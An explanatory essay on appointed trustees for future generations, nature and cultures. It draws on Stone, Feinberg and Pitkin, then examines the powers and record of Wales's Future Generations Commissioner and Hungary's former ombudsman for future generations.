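# Designated representatives for future generations, cultures and nature

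## What it means to appoint a representative for those who cannot speak

A designated representative is a person or body that a government, court or other authority appoints to speak for a party that cannot choose, instruct or dismiss it. The party may be people not yet born, a river, a language or a deity. Such a representative is also called a trustee, or a guardian if the law appoints it to act in the name of a natural feature. Wales and Hungary have had commissioners for future generations, and in New Zealand two people speak for the Whanganui River. Ordinary law has similar roles, such as the guardian who manages a child's affairs and the trustee in bankruptcy who speaks for a failed company.

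A hypothetical dam shows why people might want a representative for those who cannot speak. In a valley of 10,000 households, a hydroelectric dam would save 9,000 of them £200 a year each on electricity and cost the other 1,000, whose land it floods, £900 a year each. The gains come to £1.8 million a year and the losses to £0.9 million, so a planner who compares only these totals builds the dam. The turbines may run for sixty years, but the river below them may carry less silt and fewer fish for centuries. The totals leave out this damage, so the planner would make the same decision whether it lasted a decade or centuries.

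The planner used an aggregation scheme, which is a rule that turns many individual interests or preferences into one collective ranking or decision. A majority vote is another such rule. The valley's version simply adds:

$$W = u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$$

Here $u_i$ is what the dam is worth to resident $i$, $n$ is the number of residents, and the dam goes ahead if $W$ is above zero. (More elaborate schemes multiply each $u_i$ by a weight.) Something counts only if it affects one of the $u_i$. The fish, for example, count if an angler would miss them, and only as much as the angler would mind losing them.

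Judges have reasoned similarly. In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), Justice William O. Douglas of the US Supreme Court weighed a new dam partly by the profits that fisheries would lose, about $12 million a year, and held up the project for further findings. Although Douglas was the justice most sympathetic to conservation, Stone (1972) found his reasoning incomplete and asked, in the law review article *Should Trees Have Standing?*, why the environment should matter only as somebody else's lost profit.

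Stone wanted to count a holistic good, meaning something that people value in a whole, such as an intact river or a living language, and that is not the sum of what individuals experience. The planner's total already includes the anglers' affection for the river. It includes the river's intactness only as the object of that affection, so if the anglers move away, the intactness is no longer counted.

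### Three kinds of represented party

The people who will live in the valley in 2150 will be individuals with their own tastes and electricity bills, like the present residents. The formula leaves them out only because they haven't been born yet, and in principle it can be corrected by adding them. Stone (2010), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a book that grew out of the article, gives an example with whales. A mass slaughter would feed many people, and the meals might be worth more than the pleasure that whale-lovers now alive take in whales. But if the whales survive for another thousand years, the satisfaction of all the generations who enjoy them might outweigh the hunger of the present one. This argument uses the planner's method but counts more people, so it gives no reason to spare the whales if later generations don't care about them.

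Adding future people to the list is hard in practice because nobody knows how many to add or what they will want. Stone raises the further difficulty that the present generation partly shapes those wants. Descendants who grow up with few wild animals and excellent electronics may be just as happy as those who grow up with whales. A trustee therefore cannot guess what future people will want and defer to that guess, because the trustee's decision will help determine what they want. This is still a problem about representing individuals who happen to be absent.

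A river may have no point of view. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the classic argument for this in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974). He held that interests are made up of wishes, drives, aims and directions of growth, and that mere things have none of these. In his view, people may have a duty to keep a beautiful wilderness or the Taj Mahal in good repair, but they cannot do it for the thing's own benefit, because it has no good of its own. He concluded that only beings with interests can have rights, so future generations can have them but rocks and whole species cannot.

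Stone had already answered a version of this objection, that no guardian could judge what a river needs. He said he could tell from dry blades and yellow patches that his lawn needed water, and with more certainty than the Attorney General can tell whether "the United States" wants to appeal a judgment. This works well as a reply to lawyers, who represent abstract entities every day. It works less well against Feinberg, because a reservoir can hold plenty of life, of a different sort from the river's, and somebody has to decide which of the two states counts as health. Stone's solution is that the guardian should keep the natural object as close as possible to its condition when the law first gave it rights. He also saw that the object has no obvious boundaries. If one guardian sued on behalf of a stream and lost, another might sue the same polluter on behalf of the river system that contains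 the stream.

Cultures raise a different difficulty. Suppose that a fishing community with its own language lives below the dam. Its members are alive and on the planner's list, but they disagree, and some want the construction jobs. Each family that moves to town and raises its children in the majority language may gain, but many such choices can together end the language, even if nobody intends that. The language's survival is a holistic good, and a trustee for the language would argue for it, sometimes against the wishes of speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises the work of the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who warned that one person who speaks for many tends to silence some of them. Her example was a Latino representative who might speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. Unlike a river, members of a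 culture can object that their trustee silences them, or that the trustee is imposing one faction's taste on the rest.

So only the river and the culture are plainly holistic cases. A trustee for future people adds missing entries of a kind the scheme already accepts, whereas a trustee for a river or a language asks the scheme to count something for which it has no entry. The parties' interests can overlap, since unborn children may one day want the river and the language too. But a successful commissioner for future generations is only weak evidence that a similar office would work for a language.

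### Pitkin's account, and where it breaks

Most political theorists who write about representation start from Hanna Pitkin's book *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin divides the formal side of representation into authorisation and accountability. Authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the position, usually an election. Accountability is the power of constituents to punish a representative who ignores them, usually at the next election. Neither includes a standard for doing the job well, so Pitkin turned to what representatives do and defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

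Pitkin also took up an old debate about how closely a representative should follow the voters. A delegate does what constituents say they want. A trustee, in the narrower sense used in this debate, follows his or her own judgement of what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgement to their opinion betrays them. Pitkin thought each side was partly right, since the representative must really act, but the represented must also in some sense act through the representative.

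A party that cannot speak cannot have a delegate, because it cannot give instructions. Feinberg drew a similar line between an agent who is a mouthpiece and an expert whom the principal leaves free to decide. An animal cannot use a mouthpiece but might, he thought, be the passive client of an expert. Even then, a cat cannot hire the expert, give new directions, approve the result, cancel the arrangement or decide to waive a right, as an ordinary client can. Feinberg did not dismiss representing a cat as nonsense, because courts impose lawyers on unwilling defendants and trustees act for small children who never agreed to it, but he allowed that it might be unwise. His conclusion seems right, and it leaves the question of what safeguards such representation needs.

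A trustee is still authorised, but never by the party the trustee represents. The unborn and rivers cannot hold a trustee accountable in Pitkin's sense, because they cannot vote anyone out. Members of a culture could in principle do so, but the trustee would then answer to a majority of living members, which may not be what the survival of their language requires.

Later theorists have looked for substitutes. Jane Mansbridge argues that sanctions often fail even among voters, and that it can make more sense to focus on choosing a representative who already wants what the represented want, and then require that person to explain their actions. This approach works fairly well for those who cannot speak, but the appointing body has to judge whether a candidate's aims match a river's interests, and the river cannot correct a mistake. The explanations also go one way, as in a supreme court's published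 opinions, because the represented cannot ask questions in return.

Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven ways to constrain international organisations, which no electorate can remove. Superiors can dismiss an official, outside bodies can supervise, funders can withhold money, courts can impose penalties, peers can criticise, investors and consumers can take their business elsewhere, and a bad reputation can hurt. Most of these can be used against a trustee. But living people control them all, and the trustee's job is often to tell living people that they are taking too much. A minister can cut a commissioner's budget as easily for being effective as for being lazy.

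Pitkin's own account sets a stricter test. She wrote that the represented must be capable of action and judgement, and that their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant". Future people will pass this test once they have wishes, though they may object to what a trustee did in their name too late for the trustee to hear. Members of a culture already pass it, but a river does not, so on Pitkin's terms its guardian looks more like a caretaker than a representative.

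A trustee who claims to speak for a whole culture can too easily treat a dissenting member as an outsider. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham insisted that delegates represent real individuals and groups of individuals, never a corporate whole. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Political Representation*, this helped lead to theories of accountability because it kept the representative distinct from the community.

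### Stone's guardians

Stone was more interested in what a court could do than in what representation means. By his own account, the idea came to him in a property law class, when he tried to wake up his students by asking what the world would look like if nature had rights. The question caused an uproar, and he later set out to learn whether the idea was at least coherent. He arrived at three tests. A river has legal rights of its own if someone can sue in its name, the court counts damage to the river itself, and the remedy benefits the river.

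The common law failed all three, and Stone gave two examples. In one, a factory does $10,000 of damage a year to a hundred landowners downstream, but each loses only $100, so none finds it worth suing. In the other, the damage to the stream is $10,000, but the owners who sue can prove only $3,000 of their own losses. If cleaning up costs more than that, the factory pays the owners and keeps polluting, and none of the money restores the stream. Even owners who win an injunction can give it up in exchange for money from the polluter.

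Stone's remedy borrows from the law on people who lack legal capacity. When someone can no longer manage their own affairs, concerned people show this to a court, which names a guardian. Stone proposed that a friend of an endangered forest or lake could likewise ask a court for a guardianship. He was thinking of established groups, such as the Environmental Defense Fund. The guardian could inspect the land, monitor effluents, speak at legislative hearings and sue in the land's name. Damages would go into a trust fund to pay for repairs and the guardian's fees. A court could replace a guardian who had a conflict of interest. Stone conceded that oversight would be hard where no human beneficiary has a selfish reason to keep watch, and he suggested that the Attorney General might supervise guardians as he does charitable trusts.

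He answered the objection that the Department of the Interior already looked after public land by saying that the department covered only federal land and had several goals to serve at once. He added that people want their own lawyer, perhaps most of all when the government says it is acting for them. The point applies to any commissioner who is part of the government they are supposed to criticise.

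The guardian in this scheme has two jobs, which match the division between absent individuals and holistic goods. The first is to combine human losses that are too scattered for anyone to bring to court, such as those of the man who rents out rowboats, the owner of a summer home, and people not yet born. Stone says the guardian of a lake can be seen as the guardian of unborn generations. The second job is to press claims for injuries that are no one's economic loss, such as the death of eagles and inedible crabs.

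Stone admits that the second job is hard. Suppose that a nuclear plant on the coast saves a million homes $1 a year each, but its warm water threatens a rare sea urchin, and preventing the harm would use up the entire saving. Stone suggests valuing the urchins at the cost of founding a colony elsewhere or, failing that, using an estimate "on the 'high side'", which the people affected would then have to argue down. He acknowledges that any such figure is a decision about what society will value. Guardians can demand that a court set a figure, though they have no way to discover the right one.

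Stone hurried the article into print in time for *Sierra Club v. Morton*, a case about a Disney resort in California's Mineral King valley. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled, 4–3 according to the USC Gould School of Law, that the Sierra Club had no standing, or right to sue, because the club was not itself among the injured. In his dissent, Justice Douglas, who had counted the fish as lost profits five years earlier, cited Stone and wrote that the valley should have been the plaintiff. Stone later judged that the article's reputation was out of proportion to its effect on the courts.

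### Questions to put to each case

The represented party can neither choose the trustee nor complain, so good representation depends almost entirely on how other people set up the office. The first questions are who appoints the trustee and whether the appointing body gains from the decisions the trustee is supposed to question.

The trustee also needs a mandate, a written statement of what it must protect and promote. Stone's book considers several possible objectives for a guardian of future generations, including preserving particular resources, promoting the welfare of future people and avoiding irreversible harm. These objectives can conflict. For example, a guardian of welfare could accept the loss of the whales in return for enough electronics, a trade that would violate the mandate of a guardian of particular species.

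Trustees also differ in what they have the power to do. One may be able only to publish advice, while another may be able to go to court, delay a decision or block it, and two offices with the same title can have completely different powers. The last question is who can remove the trustee, and who else has standing to object that the trustee has misrepresented the river, the language or future generations.

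## Wales: a commissioner who advises and cannot compel

The Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, passed the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act in 2015. Sophie Howe became the first Future Generations Commissioner for Wales in 2016, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. The commissioner speaks mainly for the people who will live in Wales in the future, although the Act also covers the Welsh language. The commissioner can investigate and advise public bodies, but cannot stop or delay their decisions.

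### What public bodies must do

The Act binds 55 public bodies. According to Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, they include the Welsh ministers, councils, health boards, national park authorities and the National Library of Wales. Each body must set well-being objectives, take steps to meet them and report on progress. The objectives must contribute as much as possible to seven national goals, which are for Wales to be prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, and with a vibrant culture and thriving Welsh language.

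While it does this, a body must follow the "sustainable development principle", which means meeting present needs without compromising the needs of future generations. The Act breaks the principle down into five ways of working:

- long-term: balance short-term needs against long-term ones
- prevention: act before problems occur or get worse
- integration: consider how the body's objectives affect the seven goals and the objectives of other bodies
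- collaboration: work with anyone who could help to meet the objectives
- involvement: involve people with an interest in the goals, who should reflect the diversity of the area

If a Welsh council had to decide on the dam from the opening example, it would have to consider the river after the turbines have stopped and the effect of the flooding on the fishing community's language, and talk to the families who would lose their land. It could then build the dam anyway. The Act does not weight or rank its seven goals, so it sets no figure for how much cheap electricity makes up for a damaged river. It also doesn't add the residents of 2150 to the planner's sum.

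Even people who share a single goal, such as a prosperous Wales, can disagree about what it means. In his 2025 statutory report, Walker complained that the Welsh Government still treated growth and competitiveness as core measures of success. *Is the push for economic growth creating tension between the Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2025) quotes a policy officer at the Wales TUC, the trade union federation, who found it depressing that a commissioner would dismiss growth in this way.

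### The commissioner's powers

Section 18 of the Act requires the commissioner to promote the sustainable development principle and to encourage public bodies to take account of the long-term impact of what they do. The office gives advice, does research and publishes a major report before each Senedd election. Marie Brousseau-Navarro, the deputy commissioner, divided Welsh commissioners into regulators, champions and promoters when she gave evidence to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, whose report *Fit for the Future?* (2026) reviewed the Act's first ten years. A regulator, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can enforce legal standards. A champion, such as the Children's Commissioner, defends the rights of one group, usually with a declaration of rights to rely on. The Future Generations Commissioner is a promoter, which is more like a coach. Walker told the committee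 that this was the weakest type. His office had something to gain from saying so, because it had suggested giving the commissioner a power to issue directives, but the wording of section 18 supports the description.

The Welsh Government appoints the commissioner and funds the office, so the commissioner depends on the body whose decisions the office most needs to question. Howe had been a special adviser to the Welsh Government, and Walker had been head of policy and campaigns at the Wales TUC. Shipton called both Labour insiders, and Labour ran the government that appointed them. Ministers chose people they already knew, though this doesn't show that either was timid. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion.

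The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20, is to formally review how far a public body is safeguarding the ability of future generations to meet their needs. The commissioner can examine the body's objectives, the steps it has taken and whether it followed the sustainable development principle, and can cover several bodies in one review. The commissioner may then make recommendations. Walker told the committee that a body under review must take part, provide evidence and respond to the recommendations, but need not carry them out.

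By March 2026 the commissioners had used section 20 only twice, and Howe carried out both reviews. She started the first in March 2020 and announced it in *Section 20 Review of procurement practices within the Welsh public sector* (2020). The review looked at how nine public bodies bought goods and services. Her office worked on it with Cardiff University and published the findings and recommendations for the nine bodies in February 2021 as *Procuring well-being in Wales* (2021).

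The second review, which began in January 2022, examined the Welsh Government itself. The office held more than 40 evidence sessions with ministers, civil servants and others, and described the results in *Welcome to the review into how the Welsh Government implements the Well-being*. Civil servants were proud of the Act, but some did not understand in detail how to apply it, and many felt that a run of crises left them little time for the long term. This was new information that an outsider without the power to demand evidence would have struggled to get. Howe then made a single recommendation, that the government publish a plan of improvements with timescales and report on it each year, though the government could largely decide how ambitious the plan would be.

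The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee that section 20 reviews use a lot of resources and that it was unclear whether they had led to any change. Howe replied, in effect, that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to produce action. This is plausible but hard to check, because no review is published when the threat works.

Reviews also cost extra money, which the office used to keep in reserves. After a change in accounting rules, Walker could no longer hold reserves, and the committee called the effect on section 20 reviews unacceptable. A minister may now be able to avoid a review by declining to pay for it.

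Ministers can reject the commissioner's advice, as the government's response to Walker's 2025 report shows. Walker recommended that the government ring-fence money for preventing problems and increase the amount over time, and the Auditor General for Wales, who audits public spending, asked for related measures. The government rejected both recommendations, arguing that ring-fencing takes decisions away from the institutions that know local needs and that prevention is very hard to separate from other spending. This was a reasoned reply, which the government might never have had to give without the commissioner. Mansbridge wanted representatives to explain themselves to the people they represent, whereas in Wales the government explains itself to the commissioner, who acts as trustee.

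### The M4 relief road

Shipton described the M4 relief road as a crucial moment for the credibility of the Act and of Howe's role. The Welsh Government had planned a six-lane, 14-mile motorway around Newport to relieve the busiest road in Wales. It would have crossed the Gwent Levels, a low-lying landscape with protected wildlife. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road in June 2019. By then, its estimated cost had passed £1.6 billion and the government had spent more than £100 million on it.

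During the consultation and at the public inquiry, Howe argued that the road would make the government's own sustainability policies meaningless, and that if ministers approved it, they would have no good reason to refuse smaller projects with lower emissions. She has since given other reasons for her opposition, which Mansfield reported in *Countryside charity warns against reviving M4 relief road across Gwent Levels*. She pointed out that many households have no car, and asked whether the road would use up the government's borrowing capacity mainly for the benefit of better-off people. She also questioned whether it fitted the goal of a prosperous Wales, which includes a low-carbon society.

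The inspector who ran the inquiry concluded that the road was in the public interest and that objectors had overstated the environmental harm, according to Emily Price's *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. Drakeford went against this advice, both because of the cost and because he judged that damage to the wildlife, protected sites and historic landscape of the Gwent Levels outweighed the road's advantages. He said he would have refused the road because of this damage even if the government could have afforded it.

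Howe gave ministers an argument against the scheme and may have made it easier for Drakeford to reject it, but there is no good evidence that he would have approved it without her. The decision went the way she wanted, against the inspector's advice, and Walker has said that the Act helped to protect the habitats. But Drakeford's reasons only partly match Howe's. He considered the harm to one particular landscape decisive, an argument that conservation charities also make, whereas her main points concerned emissions and consistency. The cost alone might also have ended the scheme. Ken Skates, who was transport minister in March 2026, said then that cancelling it had been right because of the cost. Howe herself was among the witnesses who told the Senedd committee how difficult it is to trace a decision directly to the Act.

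The decision didn't bind later governments either. Labour lost power in the Senedd election of May 2026, and in October the new Plaid Cymru government began an 18-month study of road-based solutions around Newport. The deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, had already ruled out reviving the old scheme, but now said the area needed better roads alongside other measures. Skates, by then leader of Welsh Labour, had changed his mind and wanted a revised relief road. Walker said any new plan "must again pass the future generations test". But the Act has no pass-or-fail test, and ministers will judge whether their own plan is good enough.

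### Challenging a decision under the Act

People have tried to use the Act to challenge public bodies' decisions, but several organisations told the Senedd committee that nobody had yet overturned a decision this way. Food Sense Wales, which works on food policy, cited failed attempts to use the Act against planning decisions about fast-food outlets.

Caer Smyth of Cardiff University explained to the committee why such challenges are hard, though perhaps not hopeless, in judicial review, where a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. Smyth thought a court could enforce at least two of the Act's duties: to take account of the five ways of working, and to take account of ministers' guidance. Both are procedural, which limits what a court can do. Residents who want to stop a takeaway near a school could argue that the council never considered prevention. If the council's papers show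 that it did, the residents would probably lose, even if the decision was bad for the children. Smyth added that courts have long enforced similar duties in environmental law, such as the rules on environmental impact assessments.

Jane Hutt, the minister responsible for the Act until the 2026 election, told the committee that the Act gives people no legally enforceable rights against public bodies, and that this was an "intentional policy choice".

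In one less-cited case, a seaweed farm called Câr-y-Môr used the Act in a successful appeal against a short-term licence, as Stephen Price reported in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*. So the Act can help someone who is already entitled to appeal. But the farm had a reason to appeal because its own licence was at stake. People living in 2100 cannot have such a reason today, and the commissioner has no express power to start a legal challenge on their behalf.

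### Encouragement or enforcement

The Senedd committee heard more argument about enforcement than about almost anything else, and critics repeatedly said that the Act's enforcement was too weak. Even the Welsh Local Government Association, whose member councils would face any consequences, said that the Act contained no obvious tools for testing whether a policy advanced the goals and set out no consequences if it didn't. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, thought that advice had made sense in the first few years, while public bodies were getting used to their duties, but that this period was over. The campaign group Climate Cymru complained that implementation often amounted to box-ticking. Nearly 350 members of the public took part in the committee's engagement work, and more often than not they felt that public bodies ignored their views.

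The Welsh NHS Confederation, the Vale of Glamorgan Council and officials from Natural Resources Wales and Public Health Wales all broadly preferred encouragement, fearing that stricter rules would replace cooperation with compliance. A council that expects its commissioner to sue is likely to tell the commissioner less and keep more defensive paperwork. Most of these witnesses came from or represented bodies that might be sued, so some scepticism is reasonable, but people with less to lose agreed with them. Jane Davidson, the former minister and one of the Act's original proponents, saw it as a constitutional framework and did not want penalties in it. Howe and the Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, also supported the current model. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, warned of what happened in Israel, where a commissioner with the power to delay legislation lasted only one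 term.

The results so far don't settle the matter. Crompton had reported in 2025 that the Act was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning, but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals. Hutt answered that everyone had known from the start that change would take time, which was why the government had set up a 20-year programme of work. She may be right, but this defence can excuse almost any result until the 20 years are over.

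The Act's goals can conflict, which makes them hard to enforce in court. A new road, for example, might make Wales more prosperous but less resilient. A judge deciding whether the road was contrary to the goals would have to choose between them, and it isn't obvious that a judge should make that choice instead of an elected minister. Howe's proposal largely avoids this problem by letting the commissioner go to court when a public body fails to comply with the requirements of a section 20 review. Whether a body has complied is a much easier question for a judge to decide.

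The committee found views fairly evenly split and worried that much stronger powers could damage the commissioner's relationship with public bodies, but it still went further than Howe. It recommended that the next government consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges against decisions contrary to the Act's principles and goals. It also asked the government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner, and to aim for the necessary legislation by early 2029, in time for the next appointment. Under that arrangement, a minister could no longer cut the office's budget alone, though the governing party would still have many of the votes in the Senedd.

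Hutt had told the committee in December 2025 that she saw no need for further change to enforcement. In the Senedd's press release, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the committee's chair, Jenny Rathbone, called on the next government to give the Act "real teeth". Plaid Cymru has been responsible for that decision since the election in May.

### Energy and data centres in 2026

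Walker began his first section 20 review, the third in the office's history, in November 2026. He had announced it in July as Project Ynni, after the Welsh word for energy. According to *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (Business News Wales, 2026), the review was then meant to examine how Welsh ministers and public bodies planned and delivered energy policy. The final list, in the commissioner's *Welcome to the review of energy policy and decision-making in Wales*, includes six councils and four Corporate Joint Committees (regional partnerships for economic development) but no ministers. Walker's office said it had consulted council leaders, community groups, experts and developers before choosing this focus, and lacked the resources to review all 55 public bodies in detail.

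Walker gave two main reasons for the review. Many people had told him that the move to renewable energy was not bringing their communities the lasting benefits it should, and Wales was not on track to meet its target of 100% renewable electricity by 2035. *A Warning from the Future* (2026), an article by Walker from that May, had put the current share at 33%. The review will look at how the ten bodies could use their land, planning duties, investments and purchasing to support renewable schemes that do more for local people. A researcher from the Institute of Welsh Affairs is doing most of the work, which is a good sign for the review's independence because the institute has had doubts about earlier reviews. Walker's office plans to write up the findings between April and June 2027. The review should produce new information because the ten bodies must give evidence, but it is too early to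 say whether it will change any decisions.

The week he launched the review, Walker also publicly called for a pause on approvals of new AI data centres in Wales until the government had issued national guidance, but he had no formal power to impose one. Mansfield noted in *What does the data centre boom mean for Wales?* that the major planned projects on a Senedd Research list would add more than 1,400 megawatts of capacity, compared with about 154 megawatts in operation in 2024. The UK Government expected one of its AI Growth Zones, areas where it wants to speed up such projects, to bring about £10 billion of investment to south Wales.

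Stephen Price reported Walker's reasons in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres in Wales*. Walker accepted that AI would be important for the country's future, but said that data centres would place heavy demands on energy and water, and that political discussion had focused on the economic benefits. He wanted guidance on how the Act applies to data centres, published assessments of their effects and an estimate of their combined impact across Wales. He also wanted developers to involve communities early. In a poll commissioned by his office, 66% of people said they were concerned about the effect of data centres on natural resources such as water and energy.

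The poll provided new information, but both it and the worries of the school pupils Walker met that week concerned people alive now. The office's *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by an invented ten-year-old from 2050, but today's ten-year-olds and their parents can already complain to a minister. Walker's demand for an estimate of the combined, long-term impact is the part of his case that most clearly belongs to a trustee for the unborn. This impact is easy to miss when planning applications are considered separately, for the same reason that the planner's totals missed the river.

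The Welsh Government did not agree to a pause. It replied that it was developing a planning policy for data centres and would publish an update before the end of the year, and that existing planning and environmental rules would apply to every proposal in the meantime. Ministers had already intervened in one case. On 11 November they took over the decision on a large data centre in east Cardiff, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to meet (Shipton, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*, 2026). Their stated reasons included public controversy and possible conflict with national policy on transport, energy and flood risk. This intervention came before Walker's call and after months of local campaigning, so it would be wrong to credit him with it.

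Walker's call for a pause on new data centres won him publicity and the support of the countryside charity CPRW, but it did not stop ministers from looking for another site. On 2 December the minister for enterprise and energy, Adam Price, announced that the government was discussing another data centre with a private investor. According to Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*, it would stand beside an energy park at Nant Helen, a former opencast coal mine north of Neath, where the government had just suspended its investment in a rail testing centre after committing more than £70 million.

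## Hungary and Israel: commissioners who could stop or delay decisions

Walker could only ask for a pause on data centres, but Hungary once had a commissioner for future generations who could ask a court to halt a harmful project, and Israel had one who could delay a vote in parliament. Neither office survives in its original form. Two academics cited Israel as a warning when the Senedd committee discussed stronger powers for the Welsh commissioner.

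### A deal between five parties

The Hungarian environmental group Protect the Future drafted a bill in 2001 with two legal experts. One of them, László Sólyom, had been the first president of the country's Constitutional Court. Two MPs introduced the bill, but the main opposition party would not support it, and a second attempt in 2006 ran out of time before the election. In 2007 the group decided it needed the support of all five parties in parliament. *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) describes how it won them over. One party objected to paying for another state institution, so the deal abolished the post of deputy civil rights commissioner. The main opposition party agreed because the new ombudsman would have strong powers to investigate state authorities.

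The timing also helped, because the parties wanted to show that they could still cooperate after a leaked speech by the prime minister, about budget information withheld from voters before the election, had embittered Hungarian politics. Protect the Future called a press conference straight after the talks, which made it embarrassing for anyone to back out. The law, which parliament passed almost unanimously in late 2007, included about 85% of the powers the group had proposed.

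The parties found it harder to agree on a person. The President of the Republic nominated the commissioner, and parliament had to approve the choice by a two-thirds majority. Sólyom, by then the President, had not consulted the parties about his candidates, and they rejected the first three. In May 2008 they elected the fourth, Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer.

Fülöp's term was six years, two years longer than the electoral cycle. Removing him early required a two-thirds majority and exceptional reasons. Parliament set his budget, about 267 million forints in 2009, whereas in Wales the government appoints and funds the commissioner. He had a staff of 35, including 19 lawyers.

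### What Fülöp could do

Suppose a Hungarian authority had licensed the dam from the opening example. Anyone could have complained to Fülöp, or he could have opened an investigation himself. His staff could have entered the company's premises and read its documents without a court's permission. If the licence looked unlawful and the dam threatened irreversible damage, he could have asked for the licence to be suspended. He could also have called on the company to stop any harmful activity and to reply by a set deadline. If the reply was unsatisfactory, he could have asked a court to halt the work and order the company to repair the damage. He could have appealed against the licence or joined a lawsuit by the flooded families. If the problem was the law itself, he could have petitioned the Constitutional Court to review it.

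Ministries had to consult him on every bill that affected the environment, and he could speak in parliament. But his recommendations were not binding, and when he went to court, the judges decided the outcome. Unlike the Welsh commissioner, he could make a judge review a decision, sometimes before the damage was done.

Fülöp's mandate was narrower than his title suggested. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman*, points out that the Hungarian constitution of the time did not mention future generations, and that the law made him responsible for the right to a healthy environment. People alive now hold that right. Tóth Ambrusné, a legal adviser in his office, conceded that the broader idea of fairness between generations had dropped out of the law, but thought that a cleaner environment would benefit later generations anyway.

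In the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016), Fülöp called his approach more pragmatic than philosophical. He believed that local communities, in which he included the unborn, knew their environmental problems best and that open discussion within them would filter out selfish, short-sighted interests. This assumes that residents and their descendants share the same interests. They often do, since a polluted aquifer harms both, but the assumption fails in the valley, where most households gain from the dam. A commissioner who relied on complaints would hear mainly from the families that lose land, and perhaps from nobody about the state of the river in two centuries.

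### The first eighteen months

From mid-2008 to the end of 2009, the office received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and completed 97. It issued 37 statements, 26 of which found that something improper had happened. These figures come from an article that Tóth Ambrusné wrote while working for Fülöp and that was not peer reviewed. The office's *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010) gives the same numbers, but these are also the office's own count. Tóth Ambrusné blamed the large backlog on the need to train staff and work out procedures while complaints were already arriving.

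Fülöp rarely used his strongest powers. By the time of the Parliamentary Commissioner's summary, his office had joined three administrative lawsuits and one civil lawsuit. It had started only one, though it planned more. It achieved most of its results through persuasion and publicity.

One success was in Budapest's District XV, where the council planned to allow denser building near a crowded motorway. Noise and air pollution there already exceeded the legal limits. Fülöp concluded that adding homes and removing green space would worsen these problems, and that the plan was incompatible with sustainable development. The council did not pass the plan and decided to have its environmental impact assessed. Fülöp did not need to go to court, and a purely advisory commissioner could have written the same statement, though a council may take advice more seriously from someone who can sue. The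 outcome most directly benefited people who already lived in the district or would soon have moved there.

Fülöp was less successful in the town of Szerencs, where the authorities had approved a power plant in the buffer zone of a World Heritage site. The site was listed for its traditional vineyards and the landscape around them, and his office found that growing energy grass would endanger both. No authority had assessed the effect on the site before approving the plant. The supervising authority still rejected his recommendations, and a court sided with it.

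A historic wine landscape is a holistic good, so Szerencs was a harder test than District XV. Fülöp could argue for the landscape, but he could not make anyone give it more weight than a power plant. His investigation had also shown that Hungary was not applying the World Heritage Convention properly. Despite the defeat, the culture ministry accepted his recommendation for a new law and involved him in drafting it. Such a law could help protect other landscapes, because officials would have to assess the effect on a site.

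His record on legislation was similarly mixed. When a forestry bill would have loosened the rules on logging, he objected to it before a parliamentary committee, and several MPs proposed amendments identical to his. He also helped secure state funding for agricultural gene banks, which keep seeds and other genetic material for later use. But he failed to change the 2010 budget, despite a public statement, a conference and a letter to the prime minister. Ministries sometimes sent him bills too late for a serious response, or not at all. The law also entitled him to help shape Hungary's position in EU negotiations, but the government never gave him the documents. This was a serious gap, since 80–90% of Hungarian environmental law came from the EU, by Tóth Ambrusné's estimate.

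### From commissioner to deputy

Fidesz, the main opposition party in 2007, came to power in 2010 with a two-thirds majority of its own, so the rule meant to protect Fülöp from any single party no longer protected him. In 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, which took effect on 1 January 2012.

On the same day, a new act ended the arrangement of four separate ombudsmen, for civil rights, data protection, national minorities and future generations. A single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced all but the data protection ombudsman. The Commissioner has two deputies, one for future generations and one for national minorities. Parliament elects the Commissioner and both deputies by a two-thirds majority for six years.

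According to Krajnyák, the official explanation of the new constitution gave no reason for such a large change. Some legal scholars defended the change, arguing that a growing number of ombudsmen would interpret the law differently and come into conflict. Fülöp argued that environmental cases needed expertise in fields from traffic to energy policy, and that this expertise would suffer in an office with one person at the top. He asked the Constitutional Court to review the abolition of the old system. The new Commissioner inherited the case but chose not to pursue it, and the Court dismissed it. Fülöp left in August 2012, nearly two years before his term would have ended.

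The deputy can still draw public attention to a threat, propose laws and take part in the Commissioner's inquiries, but has lost most of the powers Fülöp could use alone.

| Power | Fülöp, before 2012 | The deputy, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | Yes | Can only propose one to the Commissioner |
| Petition the Constitutional Court | Yes | Can only propose a petition to the Commissioner |
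| Call on a polluter to stop, then ask a court for an order | Yes | No |
| Sue polluters | Yes | No |
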